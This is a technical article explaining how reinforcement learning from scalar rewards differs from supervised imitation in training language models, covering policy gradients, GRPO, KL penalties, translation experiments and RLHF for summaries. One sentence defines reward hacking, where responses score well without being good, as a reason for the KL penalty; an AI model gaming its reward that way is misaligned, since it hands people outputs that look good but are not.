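# Reinforcement learning from scalar rewards in language models, compared with imitation

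## Two ways to train a language model: copying a target and scoring an attempt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce text, it draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Developers train such a model in stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computation and trains the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. The resulting base model can continue a document plausibly, but it has not been specifically trained to answer a question rather than, for example, follow it with more questions. The later stages, known together as post-training, add that training.

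Post-training can take two forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer shows the model a good response, called a demonstration, and trains it to reproduce that response token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL) from a scalar reward, the model writes its own response and learns from a single number that scores the result, for example 1 if the answer to a maths problem is right and 0 if it is wrong. Many models go through both, usually SFT first. The two methods update the model with nearly the same formula, but they differ in where the text comes from and what weight each piece of it gets.

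### Copying a demonstration

Write x for the prompt, y for a response and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the response's tokens. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. Here the policy is the model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the separate tokens.

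SFT starts from a collection of prompts x with demonstrations d, and adjusts the model's weights to make the demonstrations more probable:

SFT objective: maximise E[ log π(d | x) ]

SFT gradient: E[ ∇ log π(d | x) ]

E means the average over the collection, and ∇ means the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a quantity fastest. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that pre-training uses the same loss; only the data have changed, from documents in general to chosen pairs of prompt and response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes every training method by the coefficient it puts in front of each token's gradient. For SFT that coefficient is always 1, so any judgement of quality has to be made earlier, when the demonstrations are chosen. A token that the whole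 argument depends on gets the same coefficient as a comma or a mistake.

Robotics and control researchers call this procedure behaviour cloning, in which they record an expert and then fit a policy to the expert's choices. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, note that SFT inherits its weaknesses: results depend on the quality of the demonstrations, and errors compound once the model strays from the situations the expert was in. SFT is also computationally efficient. Because the whole target is known in advance, the network can compute the probabilities of all its tokens in one parallel pass, whereas it must sample a new response one token at a time.

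### Scoring an attempt

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop, which Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, set out in four steps. Take a prompt, sample one or more responses from the current model, give each a score, and change the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then take the next prompt and sample again, now from the changed model. The score r(x, y) may be a verifiable reward, which a fixed procedure computes by comparing the answer with a known one or by running tests on a program. It may also come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate a response. The objective is the average score of the model's own responses:

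RL objective: maximise J = E[ r(x, y) ], with y sampled from π

Here the weights affect the objective only by changing which responses the model is likely to write, and this makes the gradient less obvious than in SFT. For one prompt, write the average out as a sum over all possible responses:

J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

The weights appear only in π, so differentiating gives

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

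This is correct but useless as it stands, because nobody can enumerate every possible response. The way out is an identity from school calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting it in gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The sum is now an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling. This formula is the policy gradient. To apply it, we sample a response, compute the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely, and move them along that direction in proportion to the response's score.

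The reward r enters the last line only as a multiplier, so it does not need to be differentiable. It can be a test suite's "pass" or "fail", or a person's thumbs-up. Training differentiates only the model's log π, which SFT also differentiates.

The method is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described networks of units that behave randomly and all receive the same reward number after each trial. Williams proved that a simple rule for adjusting the weights moves them, on average, in a direction that increases the expected reward, and named the family of such rules REINFORCE. In the paper's episodic version, the network acts for many steps and receives a single reward at the end, as a language model does when it writes a response that is then scored.

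### Three answers

To see how the two updates differ, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A and B are correct, C is wrong, and the demonstration happens to be A.

The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each option, using the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to 1. The gradient of an option's log-probability is then 1 minus its probability with respect to its own logit, and minus each rival's probability with respect to that rival's logit. So SFT on A gives (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). SFT pushes down every option other than the demonstration in proportion to its probability, so the largest downward push lands on B, which is correct and was the most probable option.

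RL depends on which answer the model samples. The table lists each possibility, together with the average.

| Update | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstration A | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| RL when the model samples A (chance 0.2, reward 1) | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| RL when the model samples B (chance 0.5, reward 1) | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| RL when the model samples C (chance 0.3, reward 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
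| RL on average | 0.06 | 0.15 | −0.21 |

When the model writes A and scores 1, the RL update equals the SFT update exactly. The updates differ in the other 80% of samples, mainly when the model writes B, which RL also rewards. The averages in the last row also follow from a formula for the case of a single choice. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula, in which the expected gradient on an option's logit is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the expected reward. The expected reward here is 0.7, so A gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, B gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and C gets 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21. Both correct answers rise, B more than A because it was already more likely.

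Adding a tenth of each vector to the logits raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.700 to about 0.704 under SFT and to about 0.707 under RL, although the RL vector is only about a quarter as long. SFT gains less because part of its update moves probability from one correct answer, B, to the other, A. With enough training, SFT leaves only A, while RL eliminates C and keeps both A and B, with B's lead over A growing. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) describes the same effect in whole responses as a bias towards existing behaviour, because the samples come from the model and so most of the gradient comes from responses that were already probable.

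One can also write SFT as an unusual kind of RL. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats it as a policy gradient on somebody else's samples, with every sample counted as equally good. Jiang and colleagues instead keep the model's own samples and give a reward only when a response exactly matches the demonstration. That reward is one divided by the response's probability. In the example, the model writes A one time in five, so A earns a reward of 5, and the average update is again (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). The reward grows as the demonstration gets rarer, which offsets how seldom the model samples it, so SFT can teach a response that the model would practically never write.

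Plain RL has no such compensation. If the probability of A falls to 0.001 while B and C keep their old proportions, the SFT push on A's logit is 0.999 and the expected RL push is about 0.0004. This hardly matters for the score as long as B is correct, since the model can improve by writing B more often. But if A is the only correct answer, the whole expected gradient shrinks to about 0.001 in size. A gradient that small normally suggests that the model has little left to gain, but here the model is wrong 999 times in 1,000.

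Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients the policy eventually reaches the best answer, but their bound on how long this takes grows as the lowest probability the policy gives that answer during training shrinks. With sampled gradients, the policy may never reach the best answer. Williams noted that in the simplest two-action case the rule always settles on one action and has some chance of settling on the worse one.

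Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version for language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The expected gradient for a prompt has an upper limit that goes to zero as the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses goes to zero, however low the average reward is. They then looked for such prompts in a text-generation benchmark, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the benchmark's seven datasets had a considerable number of prompts on which almost all responses scored badly, and RL did little for those prompts. Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem, but a short round of SFT helped. On some datasets, RL after SFT on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward that it reached after SFT on all of them. These models are old and small, but the theorem does not depend on size. It supports the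 usual practice of doing SFT before RL, because RL depends on successes that the model samples at least occasionally, and SFT can make good responses likely enough to be sampled.

### Better or worse than usual

In the table above, a sample of C changes nothing, because its reward is zero. That seems wasteful, since the model has just made a mistake. Practical methods therefore subtract a comparison value b, the baseline, from the reward:

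∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

This does not change the direction of training on average, because the extra term, b × E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ], is zero. By the logarithm identity, the expectation equals Σ ∇π(y | x), the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is 1 whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero. The value of b may depend on the prompt, but the proof requires that it not depend on the particular response it is compared with. Han and Hu (2026) state this condition carefully in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*.

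Take b = 0.7, the expected reward in the example. A sample of A or B now has weight 0.3 instead of 1, and a sample of C has weight −0.7, which gives an update of (0.14, 0.35, −0.49). The average over the three cases is still (0.06, 0.15, −0.21), but the variance of a single sampled update, summed over the three logits, drops from about 0.32 to about 0.08. An equally reliable step therefore needs only about a quarter as many samples. Williams proved that any baseline of this kind leaves the average update unchanged, but had no theory of which one is best. The support for comparing with past rewards came from simulations that Richard Sutton ran in 1984 on networks of a single unit, in which REINFORCE with such a comparison did better than every other algorithm in the study.

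A response's advantage is its reward minus its comparison value. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, but a negative update does not specify which response should replace it. When C loses probability, B gains more than A because B was more likely to begin with. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for next tokens: when several continuations are likely, the probability that a penalised token loses goes mostly to the other likely ones. This is useful if those alternatives are good, but if B were wrong too, penalising C would at first mostly make another wrong response more likely.

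The baseline has to come from somewhere. One option is a value model, a further network that predicts the expected reward. A cheaper one is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them with each other. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes this route. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

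advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the model writes 16 responses and 4 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct response then gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero. If only one of the 16 were correct, it would get about 3.87 and the others about −0.26 each, so a correct response counts for more when correct responses are rarer.

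If all 16 responses fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update. The model learns nothing about that prompt from the computation used to generate them. The same happens when all 16 succeed, though that is less of a loss. The all-fail case is the sampled counterpart of the vanishing gradient. At a success rate of one in a thousand, all 16 responses fail about 98% of the time.

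The group mean includes the response under comparison, which breaks the condition in the proof. Han and Hu show that this hardly matters if the method only subtracts the mean. Comparing each response with the mean of the others gives 0.8 and −0.27 for the group above, instead of 0.75 and −0.25. The second pair is 15/16 of the first, and a slightly different learning rate makes up for that constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation does matter, because it changes how much one prompt counts relative to another.

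### One number for every token

A response may run to thousands of tokens and earn one score. How does the score reach the tokens? Since log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, multiplying it by the advantage multiplies every term of the sum:

advantage × ∇ log π(y | x) = advantage × ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + advantage × ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

So each token gets the same advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as broadcasting, and in code it means copying one number to every token in the response. If a failed solution has nine correct steps and one wrong one, and its advantage is −0.58, all ten steps get −0.58. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response earned its score, and this method does not do this for a single response. Williams remarked that spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps makes learning especially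 slow.

Giving every token in a response the same number works on average. Suppose that at some point in a solution the model is equally likely to continue with "multiply" or "add", and that "multiply" leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and "add" 20%. The overall success rate from that point is 40%. In any one response, "multiply" may be rewarded or penalized for reasons unrelated to it. Over many responses these unrelated effects cancel, and "multiply" averages 0.2 above the overall rate while "add" averages 0.2 below it. A token that makes no difference to success averages zero relative to that rate. The shared number is therefore a noisy estimate of each token's contribution, and more samples reduce the noise.

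A value model can cut the noise by predicting the expected reward after each partial response, so that a token gets credit when the prediction rises and blame when it falls. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method for RL from human preferences before GRPO, does this. But the value model is another large network to train and hold in memory. Wang and colleagues describe the usual setup as having four: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen reference model. Han and Hu add that values for partial responses are often hard to estimate, which is much of the appeal of doing without them.

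### Many choices or one

The literature describes this setting in two ways that can look contradictory. The first treats the response as a sequence of decisions. The state at each step is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. The reward is zero until the model emits its end marker. This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. The second treats the whole response as one action, after which the episode ends. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout.

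Both descriptions are correct, and they lead to the same policy gradient, because the log-probability of the single large choice is the sum of the log-probabilities of the small ones. *Back to Basics* (2024) prefers the single choice because the reward arrives only for the complete text. The step-by-step description suits methods with a value model, which can evaluate partial responses. It also shows how many choices the model makes. Clay and colleagues estimate that a conversation of several turns can easily involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 moves for well-known game-playing systems.

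### Whose text, and how far from the start

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the model under training, and off-policy when they come from another source. SFT on demonstrations is off-policy. The RL loop is on-policy in principle, since the derivation above averages over the current model's own responses. In practice it is only approximately on-policy, for two reasons given by Han and Hu. First, developers generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two produce slightly different probabilities even from identical weights. Second, in systems that generate and train at the same time, some responses come from a version of the model a few updates old.

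The standard correction weights each sample by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The two descriptions lead to different corrections. For a whole response, the ratio is a product over tokens, so a discrepancy of 1% per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A few samples can then outweigh all the others. Ratios for single tokens vary much less, but they correct only for the choice of each token, not for the text before it. The result is the gradient of a substitute objective that is reliable only when the current model is close to the one that generated the samples. PPO adds a clip, which limits how much a changed ratio can add to the objective.

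Over a whole training run, a different distance matters. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, weighted by the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each response.

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero when the two are identical. The order matters too. Maximising the SFT objective is the same as minimising the divergence with the demonstrations first and the model second, which becomes large when the model gives little probability to something the demonstrations contain. RL methods often use the opposite order, with the model first and a frozen copy from before RL second, and subtract it from the reward:

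maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This KL penalty grows when the model favours responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. Clay and colleagues give two purposes for it, which are to keep the language fluent and to discourage reward hacking, where responses score well without being good. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. In the three-answer example, with β = 0.5, the best policy gives A 0.27, B 0.675 and C 0.055. C has nearly disappeared, while A and B keep their earlier ratio of two to five. They earn equal rewards, so changing the ratio would increase the penalty without increasing the reward. The original form of GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the advantages, so a group of 16 failures may still move the weights slightly back towards the reference model.

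### Who wrote the response, and what the feedback covers

SFT and RL differ in whose outputs the model learns from and in how detailed the feedback is, and these two things can vary independently. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses a chess analogy to separate them. RL is like playing games without a coach and finding out only who won. Imitating a strong model's output is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come from positions a beginner rarely reaches. A third possibility is a coach who grades every move of the beginner's own games.

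In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the response, and a stronger teacher model supplies a probability for each token the student chose. The student's advantage on a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In one example, the student had to recognize that ice cubes melt in a frying pan, but it treated the question as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties. The final answer was also wrong but received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens. A single score for the whole response does not distinguish between these tokens, and the information it provides does not grow with the response's length.

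The difference can be large. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which a small model already trained on a teacher's text scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. RL raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. The comparison leaves out the resources used to create the teacher, and distillation is of little help on problems where no better model exists to act as the teacher.

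The remaining combination is text from elsewhere with one judgement per response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), in its usual form, belongs here. It uses a fixed collection of response pairs in which somebody has marked the better response, and raises the probability of that response while lowering that of the other. Wang and colleagues show that every token within a response gets the same coefficient, as in RL with a single score.

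| | Feedback on each token | One judgement on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| **Another person or model wrote the response (off-policy)** | SFT on demonstrations | DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs |
| **The model under training wrote the response (on-policy)** | On-policy distillation | RL from a scalar reward |

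## Machine translation, 2015 to 2019: training on a whole-sentence score

Researchers began using scalar rewards in neural text generation in the mid-2010s, largely in machine translation. Translation models of the time were small networks trained by imitation. Given a German sentence and the start of its English reference translation, the network learned to predict the next English word. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized this procedure on two grounds in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and used REINFORCE to address both.

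One complaint is that during training the model continues only the beginnings of correct reference translations, but in use it must continue its own output, including its mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias. After a wrong word, the model must continue text unlike the text it trained on, which makes another mistake more likely.

The other complaint is that training and evaluation measure different things. Training raises the probability of each reference word, but researchers judged the finished translation by BLEU, a score for the whole text. BLEU measures what share of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. REINFORCE can use BLEU as a reward even though BLEU is not differentiable.

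Data as Demonstrator (DAD), an earlier and simpler remedy for exposure bias, sometimes feeds the model its own predicted word in place of the reference word, but keeps the reference's next word as the target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", DAD trains it to write "walk" again, because that is the reference's fifth word. A score for the finished sentence avoids this problem because it does not prescribe a word for each position.

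### MIXER

REINFORCE could not do the job alone. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words or more and sentences of 10 to 30 words, an untrained network has almost no chance of writing anything that earns a useful score. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. A network trained by imitation is in a much better position: by their estimate it is choosing among about 50 plausible next words, where an untrained one is choosing among about 10,000. Their algorithm, Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce (MIXER), therefore starts with imitation and hands over to REINFORCE from the end of the sentence backwards. For translation, it worked as follows:

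1. Train by imitation alone for 25 epochs, meaning 25 passes through the data.
2. For five more epochs, use imitation for all but the last three words of each sentence. The model writes those three itself, and REINFORCE updates them according to the BLEU score of the result.
3. Lengthen the part that the model writes by three words and train for another five epochs.
4. Repeat step 3 until the model writes the whole sentence and no imitation is left.

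At each word, a small linear predictor estimated the final reward from the network's internal state, and this estimate served as the baseline. With the gradual handover, the model started exploring from a correct prefix with only a few words left to choose. Mixing the two losses without the handover was not enough for training to make progress from a random start.

The translation data were about 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talk subtitles. The researchers also tested MIXER on captioning images and writing headlines for news articles. They scored the headlines with ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's pairs of adjacent words that the output contains.

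| Task and metric | Imitation | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |

MIXER was best on all three tasks, but probably not for the same reason each time. In translation, DAD got about 80% of MIXER's gain without a sentence score, so most of the benefit may have come from training on the model's own prefixes. For headlines, DAD made the results worse, and the sentence score seems to have mattered much more. The choice of score also mattered. A headline model trained on ROUGE-2 got a BLEU score of 5.80, worse than the 8.16 from imitation, while one trained on BLEU got 9.32.

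### How quickly mistakes add up

The theory behind exposure bias comes from robotics. Suppose that, in situations the expert reaches, an imitator disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that over T steps, each costing at most 1, the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T reflects the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other the number of later steps a mistake can spoil.

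For example, suppose that ε = 0.001 and that every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. A 100-step task then loses about 4.9 steps on average, and a 200-step task loses about 18.8. If each mistake affected only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss does grow quadratically on some problems.

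The DAgger algorithm (short for Dataset Aggregation) corrects the learner in the situations that its own actions lead to. It trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, lets the policy act, and asks the expert what to do in each situation the policy reaches. It adds the answers to the dataset, retrains on all of it and repeats. The main term in the bound on the excess cost becomes uTε, with ε now measured on the situations collected during training. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with the length T. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

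In a kart-racing game, plain imitation did not improve as the expert recorded more laps. The laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. The improvement was smaller on a task closer to text, which was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. Imitation got 83.6% of letters right, and DAgger got 85.5%.

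DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do next in any situation. Ranzato and colleagues point out that in text generation, computing the best next word after an arbitrary prefix is generally intractable. Scoring a finished sentence against a reference is easy, so a scalar reward was a practical way to train on the model's own prefixes.

### When imitation avoids quadratic growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with the loss that language models use, imitation from recorded demonstrations can be better suited to long outputs than the T²ε bound suggests. The older argument multiplies the average error per step by T to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the output. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly, which is possible because the SFT objective sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens and so fits the distribution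 of whole responses.

Suppose there are n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, and the learner chooses among N policies, one of which is the expert's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward. The length T does not appear. If each response gets one score between 0 and 1, R is 1 however long the response is. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the bound grows linearly.

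The bound can still depend on length through N, which would grow with T if the model used separate weights at each position, but transformers share their weights across positions. People also do not write deterministically. For a nondeterministic expert, the bound on the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations, but with one score per response it still does not depend on length. Under the same conditions, no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can improve on these guarantees for every set of policies.

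The hardest condition to meet is that the model must be able to represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when it cannot, next-token training in some problems returns a model whose squared distance from the target is about T times that of the best model available. Any objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. The paper suggests that such a mismatch may arise when fitting a model of limited size to all the text on the internet, or when training a weak student on the outputs of a powerful teacher. The second is a common use of SFT.

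The experiments by Foster and colleagues also gave mixed results. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same or fell as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the one language task, where a small transformer had to close brackets in the right order, the shortfall rose with length. The researchers attribute this to the task itself getting harder, and found that the expert network's weights were larger for longer sequences. That explanation is plausible, but the result still lacks a clear demonstration on text.

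### A wrong word stays on the page

A kart near the edge of the track can steer back to the middle, but a language model can only append tokens, and this difference affects u. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains quadratic growth as the inability to recover from a mistake. In a translation, everything the model writes is part of the answer, so it can do little about a wrong word. If only a final answer counts, the model can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, so the mistake adds a few tokens. But the model must have learned to do this, and polished demonstrations seldom contain such corrections.

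*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested recent models on long tasks made of simple steps and found that they made more errors when the context contained their own earlier errors. With Gemma 3 12B, removing older turns from the context helped considerably, though this works only if the task does not depend on them. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect did not depend on size among Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared in thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The test involved looking up numbers and keeping a running total, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

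### Did the reward cause the gains?

By the late 2010s, reward training had a mixed record in translation. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) reported the best result up to that time on a standard Chinese–English test, but described the training as unstable. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) noted that strong systems were hard to improve this way, and that Google researchers had raised BLEU with RL in 2016 without a matching gain in human evaluations.

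In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) ran a control that earlier work had lacked. They trained a German–English transformer with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU, which raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

With a constant reward, the average update is zero, but individual updates are not. Suppose a token has probability 0.9. Nine times in ten, the model samples it, and its logit rises by 0.1 times the learning rate. One time in ten, the model samples another token, and the logit falls by 0.9 times the learning rate. These changes cancel over many samples, but a translation model rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts the likely token's logit only rises. Choshen and colleagues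 called this the peakiness effect. It can improve translations without teaching the model which ones are good, because the model more consistently chooses the words it already rated most likely.

They also simulated a single word choice, starting from a real model's probabilities and giving the highest reward to one target word. Within 100,000 updates, the target became the most likely word only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, it hardly moved in a million updates. In the real system, when the correct word was not already first, it was fourth or lower about half the time. The simulation assumes that only one word is correct in each context, which is stricter than real translation, but its results match the slow learning from rare successes expected with policy gradients.

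Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* with experiments in two settings. In one, the model had already trained by imitation on the talks they then used for RL. In the other, it had trained on a different collection (WMT15) and had to adapt to the talks. The table gives BLEU scores on the talks.

| Further training | Already trained on the talks | New to the talks |
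|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Imitation of reference translations | – | 29.38 |

For the model new to the talks, the constant reward sharpened the probabilities more than the BLEU reward did, but the score did not change, so sharpening cannot explain the gains in that column. The left-hand column is closer to what Choshen and colleagues tested, since they also rewarded a model on data it had already imitated. The gains there are small under any reward, which fits Kiegeland and Kreutzer's explanation that the model had little left to learn. The two papers still disagree about the constant reward, which gave 0.41 points in one and 0.01 in the other. They also disagree about low-ranked words,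 since Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that more varied sampling moved some correct words up from the lowest ranks.

Minimum risk training was the most effective reward method in the table, even though Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not exactly maximise the expected reward. It samples several translations of a sentence and compares them with each other, much as GRPO later did. But imitating the references beat every reward method by more than two points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that RL is most promising where someone can score translations but no reference translations exist.

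### Reward training of translation models in 2025 and 2026

Reward training is now an established option for translation. It starts from much stronger models than it used to, and the reward is often a better metric than BLEU. *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent systems. R1-T1 (2025) uses COMET, a neural network that rates translations, as its reward. Google trained TranslateGemma (2026) with SFT and then with RL against several learned quality metrics.

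An and colleagues compared RL with SFT on Swiss legal texts, using three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and about 20,000 sentence pairs. Their GRPO reward combined a check on the output format with ChrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters. RL improved translations more than SFT did, although it made one pass through the data and SFT was allowed up to ten. ChrF was also one of the four evaluation metrics, which favours RL on that metric, but RL had the best results overall. The RL models reasoned in writing before they translated, which may have helped, but SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 was not consistently better than SFT on the translations alone.

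## Summaries judged by people: when scoring is easier than writing

Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that RL suits tasks where people can score an output but nobody has written a reference. Summarisation is close to this because, although references exist, overlap with them is a poor measure of quality. Two good summaries of the same text may share few words. Most readers can still say which of two summaries is better. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used such comparisons to train a reward model, then trained a language model using its score as the reward.

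The texts were posts from the discussion site Reddit whose writers had added a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Training had three stages:

1. Train a model by SFT to write the TL;DR that belongs to each post.
2. Show people a post with two summaries, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to their choices.
3. Train the SFT model with PPO to raise the reward model's score, less a KL penalty.

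A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, which outputs one number in place of token probabilities. It reads the post and the finished summary. People supply only choices, never numbers, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

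If two summaries have equal scores, the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. A summary that scores 1 point higher than the other has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every summary of a post doesn't change them.

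In OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared each model's summaries of unseen posts with the TL;DRs that the posts' writers had supplied. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a model about ten times as large, trained only by SFT, won 43%. Reward training therefore produced summaries that people usually preferred to the demonstrations, which imitation failed to do even with a much larger network. People also preferred summaries from training on the reward model to those from training on ROUGE.

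This test mixes the difference between RL and imitation with a difference in data, because the feedback model had learned from a large set of human comparisons that the SFT model never saw. Measuring what the reward model and the RL contribute requires giving the same comparisons to a method that uses neither.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, supplied such a method. DPO starts from the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

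π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

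The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, it is

DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

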